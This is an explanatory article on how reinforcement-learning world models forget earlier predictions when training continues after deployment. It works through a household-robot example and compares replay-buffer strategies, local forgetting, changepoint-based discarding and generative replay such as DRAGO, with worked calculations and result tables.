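# How an agent's world model forgets when it keeps learning after deployment

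## What does it mean for an agent's world model to forget, and why does it happen?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a number called the reward after an action, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. The part that chooses the actions is the policy, or actor. Some agents also have a world model, a learned part that predicts the next observation or state from the current one and an action. A world model forgets when training on new experience makes it worse at predictions it used to get right. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

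Suppose a household robot spends its first months in a kitchen, where it earns reward for putting dishes away. Its policy becomes good at handling plates, and its world model learns to predict that water runs when the tap turns, a tilted mug spills, and a glass that slides off the counter lands with a crash. Then the owner moves the robot to the living room, where it earns reward for picking up cushions and toys, and it never sees the kitchen again. It keeps training on what it encounters. Its prediction about the falling glass can become wrong even though nothing in the living room contradicts what it learned about glass.

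Some recent systems keep training in this way. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) describes a world model that updates its dynamics predictor during deployment, using the transitions the agent observes, and keeps the changes between episodes. Planning improved under all eight changes of dynamics tested. The paper warns that such updates may degrade predictions for the dynamics the model learned earlier, but its experiments did not measure this.

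### How a world model learns

A world model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. Training compares each prediction with what happened and computes a prediction loss, a number that grows with the error. Gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of examples, and examples outside the batch don't affect that step.

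DreamerV3 is a standard example. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, applied it to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, among them collecting diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human data. In its world model, an encoder compresses each observation into a short code, and a sequence model keeps a running summary of past codes and actions. From that summary a dynamics predictor guesses the next code before the observation arrives. Other outputs reconstruct the observation, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue. The total loss is

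L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep.

The prediction term L_pred measures errors in the reconstruction, reward and continuation. The dynamics term L_dyn is the KL divergence between the guessed code and the code the encoder produces once it has the observation. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The representation term L_rep uses the same divergence to push the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict.

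*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the training cycle. The agent acts and stores its experience in a replay buffer. The world model trains on sequences sampled uniformly from that buffer, then generates imagined sequences. The actor trains on these imagined sequences, along with a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The agent then acts with the updated actor, and the cycle repeats.

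In this loop, the world model and the policy affect each other. The policy determines where the agent goes and so shapes the experience stream, which is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in the order the agent encounters them. The actor learns from the model's imagined trajectories, so it can learn a wrong action from a wrong prediction. Once the last kitchen episode has left the buffer, no term of the loss depends on the kitchen.

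### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting is the increase in a model's prediction error on a set of old situations between two measurements, one taken just after it trained on them and the other after it has trained on something else. A high error alone doesn't prove forgetting, because it can have other causes. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a sequence of tasks, measuring forgetting as the average increase in loss on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence.

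A world model may predict badly because it never learned something in the first place. Chen and colleagues trained agents in a small maze. One gathered its own experience and reached the goal. Two others learned only from that agent's recorded experience. Both strayed into parts of the maze that the recordings barely covered, where the world model's loss was high, and failed to reach the goal. The median place on the successful agent's path had 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 and 37 on the other two agents' paths. The high loss was not forgetting, because the model had never learned to predict those places well.

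The fact may also have stopped being true. If the owner moves the glasses to another cupboard, a good model should drop its old prediction. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (Sun, 2026) studies this situation, in which a familiar place changes and the model must revise its old expectations to match current physical evidence. A test built from old kitchen recordings would count the updated model's correct prediction as an error, so a fair test of forgetting uses only facts that are still true.

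Loss of plasticity is another distinct failure. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) defines plasticity as the ability to learn new tasks and stability as the ability to retain old ones. A robot whose network has lost plasticity does badly in the living room, even if it still predicts the kitchen well. A robot that forgets learns the living room easily, but its predictions about the kitchen get worse. The two problems can occur together, and fixing one can worsen the other. For example, freezing the weights prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning.

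### How researchers measure it

Most experiments with agents score the whole agent. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) uses the common formula, which takes the agent's performance on a task just after training on it, subtracts its performance on that task at the end of the whole sequence, and averages the difference over tasks. A positive number means forgetting. On eight tasks from MiniHack, a set of small game worlds, with scores running from −1 to 1, one configuration of DreamerV2 (the predecessor of DreamerV3) had an average forgetting of 0.37 and a final average score of only 0.09.

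An average forgetting score can hide forgetting on individual tasks. On three simpler grid-world tasks, DreamerV2's average forgetting was −0.11, which suggests that the agent improved at old tasks after leaving them. But the learning curves showed some forgetting of a task that involves a key and a door. The score also varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

A task score depends on the policy as much as on the world model's predictions. A robot that has begun to drop plates may still predict accurately how plates fall, but have a policy that has deteriorated. Prediction error measures forgetting in the world model more directly, because it compares the model's output with what happened and does not score the agent's choice of actions. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports that in agents whose buffer never discards anything, the world models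 kept essentially everything the experiments could measure about old tasks, while the actor's behaviour decayed.

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) measures forgetting separately for two abilities of a single robot model. After plain sequential training on one further task, the model kept 8% of its earlier score at inferring actions from real observations and 78% of its score at predicting video from real actions. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the action score is a success rate and the video score is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which are logarithmic. For example, a fall from 30 to 23.4 decibels keeps 78% of the score, but the mean squared error grows more than fourfold. The model probably did lose more of its ability to infer actions than to predict video, but "largely preserved" may be a generous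 description of the video predictions.

Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of forgetting. Someone has to choose which old situations to test, and averaging the error over every pixel of every frame can easily hide the loss of one small fact.

### Why new learning overwrites old learning

A predictor with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose it estimates how loud a crash will be, on a scale from 0 to 2, from whether an object falls (1 or 0) and whether it is made of glass (1 or 0). It multiplies each of these features by its weight and adds the results.

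Fact A comes from the kitchen, where a falling glass has input (1,1) and a target noise of 2. The robot's weights are (1,1), so it predicts 1 + 1 = 2, which is exactly right. Half of the predicted noise comes from the weight for falling and half from the weight for glass. Fact B comes from the living room, where a falling cushion has input (1,0) and target 0. The current weights wrongly predict 1, and training begins on B alone.

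The error on B is 1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input. The second input is 0, so only the first weight changes. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.9, 1), then (0.81, 1), and end at (0, 1). The prediction for the cushion is now 0, which is correct. But the prediction for the falling glass has dropped from 2 to 1.9, then to 1.81, and finally to 1, which is half the true value. This happened even though the predictor was never shown a glass falling quietly.

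The two facts are compatible, since weights of (0, 2) fit both. With these weights, falling itself adds no noise and glass adds all of it. Training on A and B together would reach (0, 2), the only pair that fits both. Training on B alone need not reach it, because any weights of the form (0, anything) fit the cushion, and gradient descent stops at the pair nearest its starting point. Compatible facts can therefore overwrite each other when they share weights and the model learns them in sequence.

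A short formula gives the size of the damage. One step on B changes the prediction for A by

−(step size) × (error on B) × (overlap of A and B),

where the overlap is the sum of the products of matching inputs, here 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If the inputs had no feature in common, the overlap would be 0 and B could not touch A. In a deep network the same formula holds approximately for small steps, with the gradients of the two predictions in place of the inputs. This is gradient interference. The overlap is also what makes generalisation possible. Had the predictor been overestimating the glass as well as the cushion, the same step would have improved both predictions. A network that shared nothing between situations would not interfere with itself, but it would have to learn about every falling object separately.

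Researchers have known about this forgetting since at least 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them. They then trained it on 17 problems involving two. After a single round of the second set, it no longer answered the first set properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets, got worse at first. In another experiment, the network learned two lists of paired associations when training mixed them, but forgot the first list when it was trained on the second afterward. In 1990, Ratcliff found the same forgetting in network models of recognition memory, where one learning trial on new items could seriously damage memory of well-learned ones. Adding hidden units (the units between input and output) did not help. French argued in 1991 that overlapping activity among those hidden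 units caused the forgetting.

### Similarity, order and repetition

How much a model forgets depends on how the tasks are related and on their order. The clearest results are for linear models like the two-weight predictor. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) starts with a pedestrian detector that engineers train in one country until it works, then ship to the next. The analysis assumes that at least one setting of the weights fits all the tasks, and that training on each task continues until the fit is perfect.

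Under those assumptions, training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it. This is a projection, so it never moves the weights further from a solution that fits all the tasks. In the crash example, training on the cushion shrinks the distance from the weights to the joint solution, (0,2), from about 1.41 to 1. So the model can forget the glass while moving closer to the joint solution.

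For two tasks seen once each, how much the model forgets depends on the angle θ between their inputs. At 0 or 90 degrees there is no forgetting, whatever the targets. In between, the worst-case forgetting is proportional to cos²θ × (1 − cos²θ), which peaks at 45 degrees, the angle between (1,1) and (1,0). The glass and the cushion are therefore about as badly matched as two facts can be, because they share a weight but need different values for it.

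Repeating the tasks reduces forgetting. If the robot goes back to the glass after the cushion, the nearest fit moves the weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), and another round with the cushion moves them to (0, 1.5). The prediction for the glass is now 1.5, and after one more round trip it is 1.75, so the remaining error halves each time. For two alternating tasks separated by an angle θ, the worst-case forgetting after k rounds of training is proportional to (cos²θ)^(k−1) × (1 − cos²θ), and the angle that maximises it shrinks as k grows. After ten round trips (k = 20), the worst angle is about 13 degrees. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting on a single pass, but each return visit also corrects very little of it.

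This helps explain why findings on similarity conflict. Cao and colleagues list studies that found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, and one that found more forgetting the more closely two tasks align. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit formula for expected forgetting in linear models with more weights than the data can determine. In that formula, a wider gap between the solutions of two tasks does not always mean more forgetting. Cao and colleagues derived upper bounds that never fall as the gap widens, but they note that an upper bound cannot capture the rises and falls that others observed. We cannot safely assume that similar tasks interfere less without knowing how often each task comes back, and the papers also measure similarity in different ways.

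Order can matter even more. With no restriction on the sequence of tasks, Evron and colleagues (2022) built cases in which a model that sees each task once forgets almost everything. Neighbouring tasks in these cases are similar, so the weights barely approach the joint solution, and the last task is almost perpendicular to most of the earlier ones. When tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or come in random order, forgetting instead falls towards zero as training goes on.

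Later work improved the result for random task orders. Evron and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on forgetting that shrinks as one over the fourth root of the number of training rounds, however many weights the model has. They also proved that random order alone, with no task ever repeated, prevents catastrophic forgetting in long enough sequences. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) reached the best possible rate, 1/k after k rounds, by adding a penalty during training. By October 2026, researchers had proved the same rate for plain training, as Schliserman and Koren recount in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026). Their paper gives a simpler proof and extends nearly the same rate from squared error to smooth convex losses in general. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as many rounds at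 the fourth-root rate and twice as many at the 1/k rate.

In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trainer can do better than random order by always picking the task most unlike the current one. In experiments on synthetic data and image classification, this method reduced the average loss faster than random order. They also proved that it can fail catastrophically when each task comes only once, and that allowing repeats removes the problem.

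These theoretical results are for models far simpler than DreamerV3, although *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the analysis of cyclic and random orders to a class of deep networks. The assumption that one set of weights fits every task is reasonable for very large networks, but it excludes contradictory tasks, where forgetting would be the right response. The assumption that tasks come in a cyclic or random order is less plausible for a working agent. A robot's observations closely resemble those from a moment before, and its policy and its owner determine whether it ever returns to an earlier room. A robot that returned to the kitchen every evening would come close to the cyclic case, but the robot in the living room has switched rooms once and not returned, so neither the cyclic nor the random guarantee covers it.

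## How do replay buffers protect old predictions, and when do they fail?

A replay buffer stores records of an agent's past experience, which the agent mixes into its later training. A robot that never goes back to the kitchen can still train on what happened there. The order in which it visits rooms then matters less, because one batch of training data can contain records from both the kitchen and the living room.

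### Why a world model can learn from old records

Each record in the buffer contains an observation, an action and what followed. A glass pushed off a counter falls the same way whether an early or a later policy chose the push, so the record is a correct example for the world model either way. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes this argument for the Dreamer agents and contrasts them with agents that have no world model and learn their policy directly from stored experience. For some of those agents, old records go stale because they reflect the choices and expected rewards of a policy the agent no longer follows. Dreamer's actor also avoids this problem because it trains on new sequences that the world model generates.

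The argument holds only while the environment stays the same, and replay can preserve only what the agent once recorded.

For the crash predictor with two weights, each return to the glass halved the remaining error. Replaying a stored record of the glass has the same effect, so the robot can alternate between training on the glass and the cushion without going back to the kitchen.

Real agents usually mix old and new records in one batch instead of alternating. If we start again from weights of (1, 1) and train on both facts at every step, with the same step size of 0.1, the prediction for the glass first drops from 2 to about 1.71. It starts to rise after the eighth step and ends at 2. Training on the cushion still changes the prediction for the glass, but now the next steps correct the resulting error.

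### Which records to keep

DreamerV3 uses a FIFO buffer, which has a fixed size and discards the oldest experience first. An agent can also keep everything, or keep a random sample using reservoir sampling. Suppose the robot spends its first million steps in the kitchen and never returns, and a limited buffer holds 262,144 (2^18) observations.

| Buffer | Kitchen records after 10 million steps | Kitchen records after 100 million steps | Kitchen's share of training samples | Storage after 100 million steps |
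|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3.2 GB |
| Reservoir | about 26,000 | about 2,600 | 10%, then 1% | 3.2 GB |
| Never cleared | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10%, then 1% | 1.2 TB |

The storage column assumes uncompressed colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, a common size in these experiments. The FIFO buffer loses its last kitchen record 262,144 steps after the robot leaves the room, no matter how long the robot worked there.

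In reservoir sampling, once a buffer of size n is full, the observation at step t enters with probability n/t and replaces a stored one at random. Each stored observation therefore survives that step with probability 1 − 1/t. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives every observation so far the same chance, n/t, of being in the buffer.

An agent that samples uniformly from a buffer that keeps every record trains on the kitchen no more often than it would with a reservoir. If kitchen sequences make up 1% of the buffer, a batch of 16 sequences includes one only about 15% of the time. The advantage of keeping everything is variety, since the buffer holds a million different kitchen records instead of a few thousand.

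### Experiments with Continual-Dreamer and ARROW

Kessler and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of these rules for world models by training DreamerV2 on a series of MiniHack tasks. With a FIFO buffer, early tasks disappeared from the training data. Reservoir sampling reduced forgetting most reliably, and the team named the resulting agent Continual-Dreamer. Drawing high-reward episodes more often did no better than drawing episodes at random. Enlarging the buffer also reduced forgetting, but the agent then failed to learn the harder tasks, presumably because a larger share of its training went to old data.

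Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024), in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called WMAR that draws training samples equally from a FIFO buffer of recent experience and a reservoir covering all experience so far. After four Atari games, the first game supplied only 12.5% of the samples (a quarter of the reservoir's half), yet WMAR kept much of its early performance. Its median forgetting was 0.071, against 0.665 for DreamerV3 with the same amount of storage. However, WMAR still forgot much of the game *Crazy Climber*.

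*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) is the successor to WMAR. In the paper's experiments, ARROW had two buffers of 2^18 observations each, and DreamerV3 had one FIFO buffer of the same total size (2^19). Both agents trained on six Atari games in sequence, and separately on six visual variants of CoinRun, a platform game. Each result is a median over five seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers). A score of 0 means random play, and 1 means the score ARROW reaches when it trains on that task alone.

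| Sequence | Forgetting: ARROW / DreamerV3 | Forward transfer: ARROW / DreamerV3 | Final average score: ARROW / DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, default order | 0.115 / 2.263 | −0.190 / 0.612 | 0.553 / −0.029 |
| Atari, reversed order | 0.264 / 0.893 | −0.092 / −0.299 | 0.811 / 0.012 |
| CoinRun, default order | 0.154 / 0.416 | 0.257 / 0.503 | 0.672 / 0.847 |
| CoinRun, reversed order | −0.062 / 0.340 | 0.449 / 0.578 | 1.121 / 0.888 |

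Forward transfer measures how well an agent does while learning a task in the sequence, compared with when it learns that task alone. A negative number means the earlier tasks made the new one harder to learn.

On Atari in the default order, ARROW cut forgetting almost twenty-fold compared with DreamerV3. That ratio somewhat overstates ARROW's advantage, because DreamerV3 reached unusually high scores on one game, *Frostbite*, and the forgetting formula counts the whole fall from that peak. In the reversed order, the ratio is about 3.4. The final scores are better evidence, because in both orders DreamerV3 ended near random play on average, while ARROW kept more than half of its single-game performance.

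ARROW's reduced forgetting came with slower learning of new tasks in three of the four sequences, all but reversed Atari. The same trade-off appeared when the team varied how much of ARROW's storage went to the reservoir. On Atari in the default order, raising the reservoir's share from a quarter to a half and then to three quarters reduced forgetting from 0.341 to 0.115 and then to 0.019, but lowered forward transfer from −0.087 to −0.190 and then to −0.470. The pattern was less regular in the reversed order.

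The case for a reservoir is weaker on the CoinRun variants, which share their rules and much of their appearance. In the default order, DreamerV3 forgot more than ARROW but finished with a higher average score, although the ranges across seeds overlap.

In another Atari experiment, each agent went through the six games twice, with half the training time per visit. Between the end of the first visit to a game and the start of the second, ARROW lost 0.081 and DreamerV3 lost 1.121. On the second visit, DreamerV3 recovered to only 73% of its earlier score.

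All of these numbers are game scores, which can fall even if only the policy has gotten worse, as in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*.

### The comparison with the brain

Much of this work is inspired by complementary learning systems theory, an account of memory in mammals. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) explained this by proposing that the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and later reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. In their account, each reinstatement slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, and remote memory depends on the accumulated changes. McClelland and Goddard, in *Considerations arising from a complementary learning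 systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex*, add that the hippocampus interleaves this replay with ongoing experience, which lets the neocortex generalise as it forms memories.

In an agent, the replay buffer corresponds to the hippocampus and the world model to the neocortex. Both of ARROW's buffers, the FIFO buffer and the reservoir, therefore fit better on the hippocampal side. Alyahya and colleagues treat the FIFO buffer as the fast store and the reservoir as the slow one, but a reservoir only stores data, and the slow system in the 1995 theory is the neocortex, which learns.

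The theory also predicts that old memories eventually survive without the hippocampus. The replay experiments give no evidence that a world model's old predictions would survive without the buffer if training continues. If the crash predictor loses its record of the glass halfway through training on the cushion, further training overwrites its predictions about the glass again.

Machine replay also differs from the brain's. *Position* (2026), which argues for modular memory in learning agents, notes that the hippocampus replays whole episodes in order, unlike the replay methods common in continual learning. The difference is smaller for world models, which train on sequences (ARROW stores runs of 512 steps). *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* reports that sleeping mice replay older and newer memories in separate substates of non-REM sleep. Its results suggest that this separation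 helps the brain keep learning without interference. The ARROW experiments did not test whether a similar schedule would help an agent.

### Storage, privacy and rare events

The images in these experiments are tiny. A 640-by-480 camera image has 75 times as many pixels, which would turn 1.2 terabytes into about 90 terabytes. Video compression would greatly reduce that, but a buffer that never discards anything still grows for as long as the agent operates.

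A household robot's replay buffer can hold video of its owner's home. The owner may reasonably want the kitchen footage deleted, especially before selling the robot or sending it for repair. Deleting the footage doesn't change the model's weights, but the next round of training can then overwrite what the robot learned in the kitchen. The robot could instead rehearse on examples that a learned model generates, though this has its own problems.

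A reservoir solves the storage problem by keeping a random sample of past records, but it can lose every record of a rare event. Suppose the robot saw a glass fall 20 times in its first 10 million steps. Each of those records has a 2.6% chance of being in a reservoir of 262,144, so there is about a 59% chance that the reservoir holds none of them. After 100 million steps with no more falling glasses, that chance rises to about 95%. A buffer that never discards anything would keep all 20, but at 10 million steps uniform sampling would pick one of them only once in 500,000 draws on average.

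Kessler and colleagues tried replaying surprising episodes more often by basing each episode's chance of being drawn on how uncertain the world model was about it. Forgetting was high and performance was low. They calculated the uncertainty only once, when each episode entered the buffer, so the method could not respond to anything the model forgot afterwards. Updating the scores over time might work better.

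A whole task's share of the buffer can shrink just as a single event's can. Kessler and colleagues trained an agent for 0.4 million steps on one task and then 2.4 million on another, using a buffer that held 0.4 million steps. The reservoir failed to protect the first task, doing about as badly as a FIFO buffer. If episodes were equally long, the first task would still have filled about 14% of the reservoir. That is slightly more than the 12.5% at which WMAR kept much of its early performance, so the share of old data does not by itself predict how much an agent will forget.

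### Records that have become false

Replay also fails when the environment changes, because the buffer keeps supplying examples of how things used to be. If the owner replaces every glass with a plastic one, the stored examples of glasses breaking become wrong. A buffer that keeps old records then does more harm than one that discards them.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) tests this in an environment with two goals. At first, one goal gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2. Then the reward at the first goal drops to 1, and from then on the agent trains only in a small zone around that goal. To choose the better goal from outside that zone, the agent has to learn the new reward and still remember the rest of the environment, including the second goal.

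DreamerV2 failed this test with both large and small FIFO buffers. With a large buffer, its world model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the first goal, halfway between the old value and the new one, as expected from training on a mixture of old and new records. With a small buffer, it predicted the new reward correctly but completely forgot the reward at the second goal.

The local-forgetting buffer discards old records only near the places where the agent has new ones. To measure nearness, it uses a separate network trained early on, while the agent moves at random. The network learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and dissimilar codes to other states, and then stays fixed. When a new record arrives, the buffer finds all stored records whose starting states lie within a set distance of it. If there are already too many, it removes the oldest of them. Records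 from places the agent no longer visits therefore stay in the buffer.

DreamerV2 trains on sequences, so the team adapted local forgetting to erase only the outdated reward from a sequence and keep the rest. The world model could still learn from the movements in it. With this change, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward at the first goal and kept its predictions elsewhere. The buffer can also be small. In a simpler agent on the MountainCar task, local forgetting succeeded with about 30,000 records, while a FIFO buffer holding all 4.5 million failed.

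These tests changed only the reward, in small environments that an agent can explore by moving at random. If the dynamics changed as well, the distances between states could change, and the fixed network would then wrongly classify which records are near. Because local forgetting works like a small FIFO buffer within each neighbourhood, it may also discard records of rare events in busy places. The robot could lose its few records of falling glasses while it still works in the kitchen, if ordinary moments at the same counter count as near.

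### Deciding when to discard

Later work has tried to detect a change before discarding old data. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) monitored the dynamics loss of DreamerV3 as it controlled a simulated walking body. A running total rises when the loss stays above its recent average, and when the total passes a threshold, the agent cuts its buffer to the newest 10,000 records. Yang tested this response separately from detection by triggering the cut at the known moment of change. After the motors lost half their strength, the agent settled at an average return of 467, against 173 for an agent that kept its old data. But discarding data hurt performance after a milder change, a 50% increase in gravity. The agent levelled off at about 716, while the one that kept everything recovered to about 900.

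Each run involved a single task, so nearly all the old data concerned the dynamics that had changed. If a household robot discarded its whole buffer because a motor had weakened, it would also lose its records of glasses, taps and mugs, which are still accurate. Local forgetting is meant to prevent this loss.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple formula for when discarding helps. Suppose the agent estimates one number from N noisy records, a fraction ρ of which are out of date. If it used only the newest w records, the out-of-date fraction would be ρ_w. Using only the newest records reduces the error when

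(ρ² − ρ_w²) × M² > σ² × (1/w − 1/N),

where M is the size of the change and σ² is the variance of the noise. The left side is the bias that the old records cause, and the right side is the cost of having fewer records. With 100,000 records, 90% of them out of date, and 10,000 new ones, discarding pays once M exceeds about 1% of σ.

DreamerV3 needed a far larger change than that before discarding old records helped. When the walking body's motors dropped to 60% of their strength, training on only the newest 10,000 records gave a return 154 lower than training on all records. At 50% strength, training on only the newest records gave a return 68 higher. A world model has to learn a whole function from its data, and an actor then has to learn from the model. Extra records therefore help much more than the formula implies, so the formula is useful for predicting the direction of the effect but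 not its size.

Keeping old data helps when changes come and go. When motor strength alternated between full and half, the agent with only recent records averaged a return of 290, against 481 for the agent with its full history. With no change, the averages were 735 and 936. A mixed, WMAR-style buffer had the highest average in all three conditions where the dynamics changed (a permanent loss of strength, a disabled motor and alternating strength), but its lead was large only for the permanent loss. With no change it averaged 816, less than the agent with its full history.

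The team also tried to choose the buffer automatically, based on how the joints responded to the motors. Their method analyzed each run after it finished, estimating the size of the change and how reliably a record's age showed that it was out of date. In five runs where strength was permanently halved, it always detected the change one episode after it happened, but it picked the better buffer in only three. Across 24 runs of various kinds, it chose correctly in 19. A robot in use would have to decide sooner, without knowing whether the old conditions will return.

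## Can an agent rehearse from its own model when the old data is gone?

If the owner deletes the kitchen footage, the robot still has a world model trained on it. In generative replay, the robot uses learned models to produce new examples of kitchen events and mixes them with its experience in the living room.

Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly (2019), in *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal*, trace this kind of rehearsal to Robins, who in 1995 fed random inputs to a small network, recorded the outputs, and mixed these pairs into later training. They applied the idea to a world model that learned three Atari games in turn. After each round of training, they saved a copy of the model and had it generate sequences by starting from a random code and predicting one step after another. These imagined sequences made up half of the next round's training data. Prediction loss on earlier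 games rose far less with the imagined sequences than without them. The test was easier than the robot's situation in one respect, because the team had trained the image encoder on all the games beforehand. *Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with A Life-Long World Model* (2023) also trains a world model on generated trajectories of earlier tasks.

### How DRAGO generates old experience

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called DRAGO that keeps no data from earlier tasks. When it switches tasks, it freezes a copy of its world model and a copy of its generator. Training on the new task then repeats four steps:

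1. The frozen generator proposes a state and an action like those of earlier tasks, such as a glass at the edge of a counter and a push.
2. The frozen world model predicts the next state.
3. The current world model trains on this generated example together with real experience from the current task.
4. A new generator trains on the frozen generator's output and on states and actions from the current task, so that it covers both at the next switch.

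The generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs into short codes and reconstruct them. Decoding a random code produces a new example. The generator produces actions as well as states because an action picked at random from a continuous range may not correspond to any meaningful behaviour. One frozen world model and one frozen generator cover all earlier tasks, so storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

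The loss for the world model has two terms:

L = E_real ‖s′ − T(s, a)‖² + λ × E_gen ‖T_old(ŝ, â) − T(ŝ, â)‖².

In the first term, s is a real state, a is the action the agent took, s′ is the state that followed, and T(s, a) is the current model's prediction. E_real averages the squared error over data from the current task. In the second term, ŝ and â are a generated state and action, T_old is the frozen model, and E_gen averages over generated examples. λ sets how much the generated examples count.

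The second term compares one model with another, so it preserves the old model's mistakes along with its knowledge. In the crash predictor with two weights, the frozen copy has weights (1, 1). If the generator produces a falling glass, the copy correctly outputs 2, and the example is as useful as a stored record. But the generator might also produce a falling cushion, which the old model never learned about, and the copy then wrongly outputs 1. If both generated examples and the real cushion count equally in training, the new model settles at (0.5, 1.5) and predicts a noise of 0.5 for the cushion instead of 0. The generator therefore has to stay close to situations the agent experienced. To limit the effect of such errors, DRAGO trains on generated examples only once every 10 or 20 steps.

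### What DRAGO remembered

The tasks in the DRAGO experiments share dynamics and differ only in their reward and starting states, much as the robot's kitchen and living room share the same physics. The agent knows when the task changes. In a 27-by-27 gridworld, it learns to reach a goal in each of four rooms in turn. A door at the centre connects the rooms. In two physics simulators, a two-legged Walker and a Cheetah learn movements such as running, jumping and going backwards.

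After each room, the team mapped how accurately the world model predicted movement across the whole gridworld. An agent that simply continued training was accurate only near its current task. DRAGO stayed accurate in most of the places it had learned. A third agent kept a buffer of real data that took up about as much memory as DRAGO's generator, but it was less accurate than DRAGO.

The other tests measure how quickly an agent learns a new task that combines earlier ones, such as starting in mid-jump and then running. The agent inherits only the world model and learns its policy and reward estimates from scratch. The comparison includes elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. The table gives the average reward after 20 episodes, with standard deviations.

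| Test task | DRAGO | EWC | Plain continued training | New world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: jump, then run | 107 ± 32 | 55 ± 63 | 94 ± 39 | 27 ± 3 |
| Cheetah: jump while running | 249 ± 15 | 157 ± 100 | 129 ± 100 | 183 ± 29 |
| Cheetah: jump, then run backwards | 332 ± 11 | 30 ± 7 | 74 ± 38 | 45 ± 5 |
| Cheetah: jump while running backwards | 147 ± 34 | 118 ± 1 | 141 ± 28 | 130 ± 20 |
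| Walker: walk, then run | 332 ± 20 | 287 ± 38 | 229 ± 34 | 52 ± 3 |
| Walker: run, then run backwards | 146 ± 18 | 150 ± 3 | 129 ± 9 | 60 ± 9 |
| Walker: run backwards, then run | 230 ± 10 | 254 ± 70 | 241 ± 43 | 41 ± 18 |
| Walker: stand, then run | 266 ± 8 | 177 ± 62 | 183 ± 31 | 64 ± 32 |

DRAGO has the highest average in six of the eight tasks, but its lead is often small compared with the spread. Its range lies entirely above every other method's in only two tasks, the Cheetah's switch from jumping to running backwards and the Walker's switch from standing to running. EWC has a higher average than DRAGO on the two Walker tasks that switch between running forwards and backwards, though those differences are also within the spread. Plain continued training also beats DRAGO in one of those two tasks.

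DRAGO also helped the Walker relearn old tasks. After training on all four Walker tasks, the team used the final world model to train new policies for 40,000 steps. The reward for standing reached 871 ± 55 with DRAGO's model and 464 ± 107 with the model from plain continued training. The gaps for walking and running were smaller.

Some loss of plasticity remained. Over longer training on the new tasks, agents with the plainly trained model consistently did worse than agents that started with a new one. DRAGO reduced this problem, but a new model still gave the best result when the Cheetah had to jump while running backwards. In the table, which shows results from early in training, the plainly trained model beats a new one in seven of eight tasks. An old model can apparently help an agent early in training but slow its learning later.

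### Going back for real data

DRAGO's second part sends the agent back to places it used to know. Let e_old be the frozen model's error in predicting the next state, and e_new the current model's error. The agent receives an added reward of

σ(−log e_old) − α × σ(−log e_new),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is 0.5 in the experiments. Since σ(−log e) equals 1/(1 + e), the reward simplifies to 1/(1 + e_old) − 0.5/(1 + e_new). For errors of 0 and 4, it takes these values:

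| | Current model accurate (error 0) | Current model wrong (error 4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model accurate (error 0)** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Old model wrong (error 4)** | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The reward is highest where the old model predicts well and the current one doesn't, which is where the agent has forgotten something. It is negative in places the agent has only just learned.

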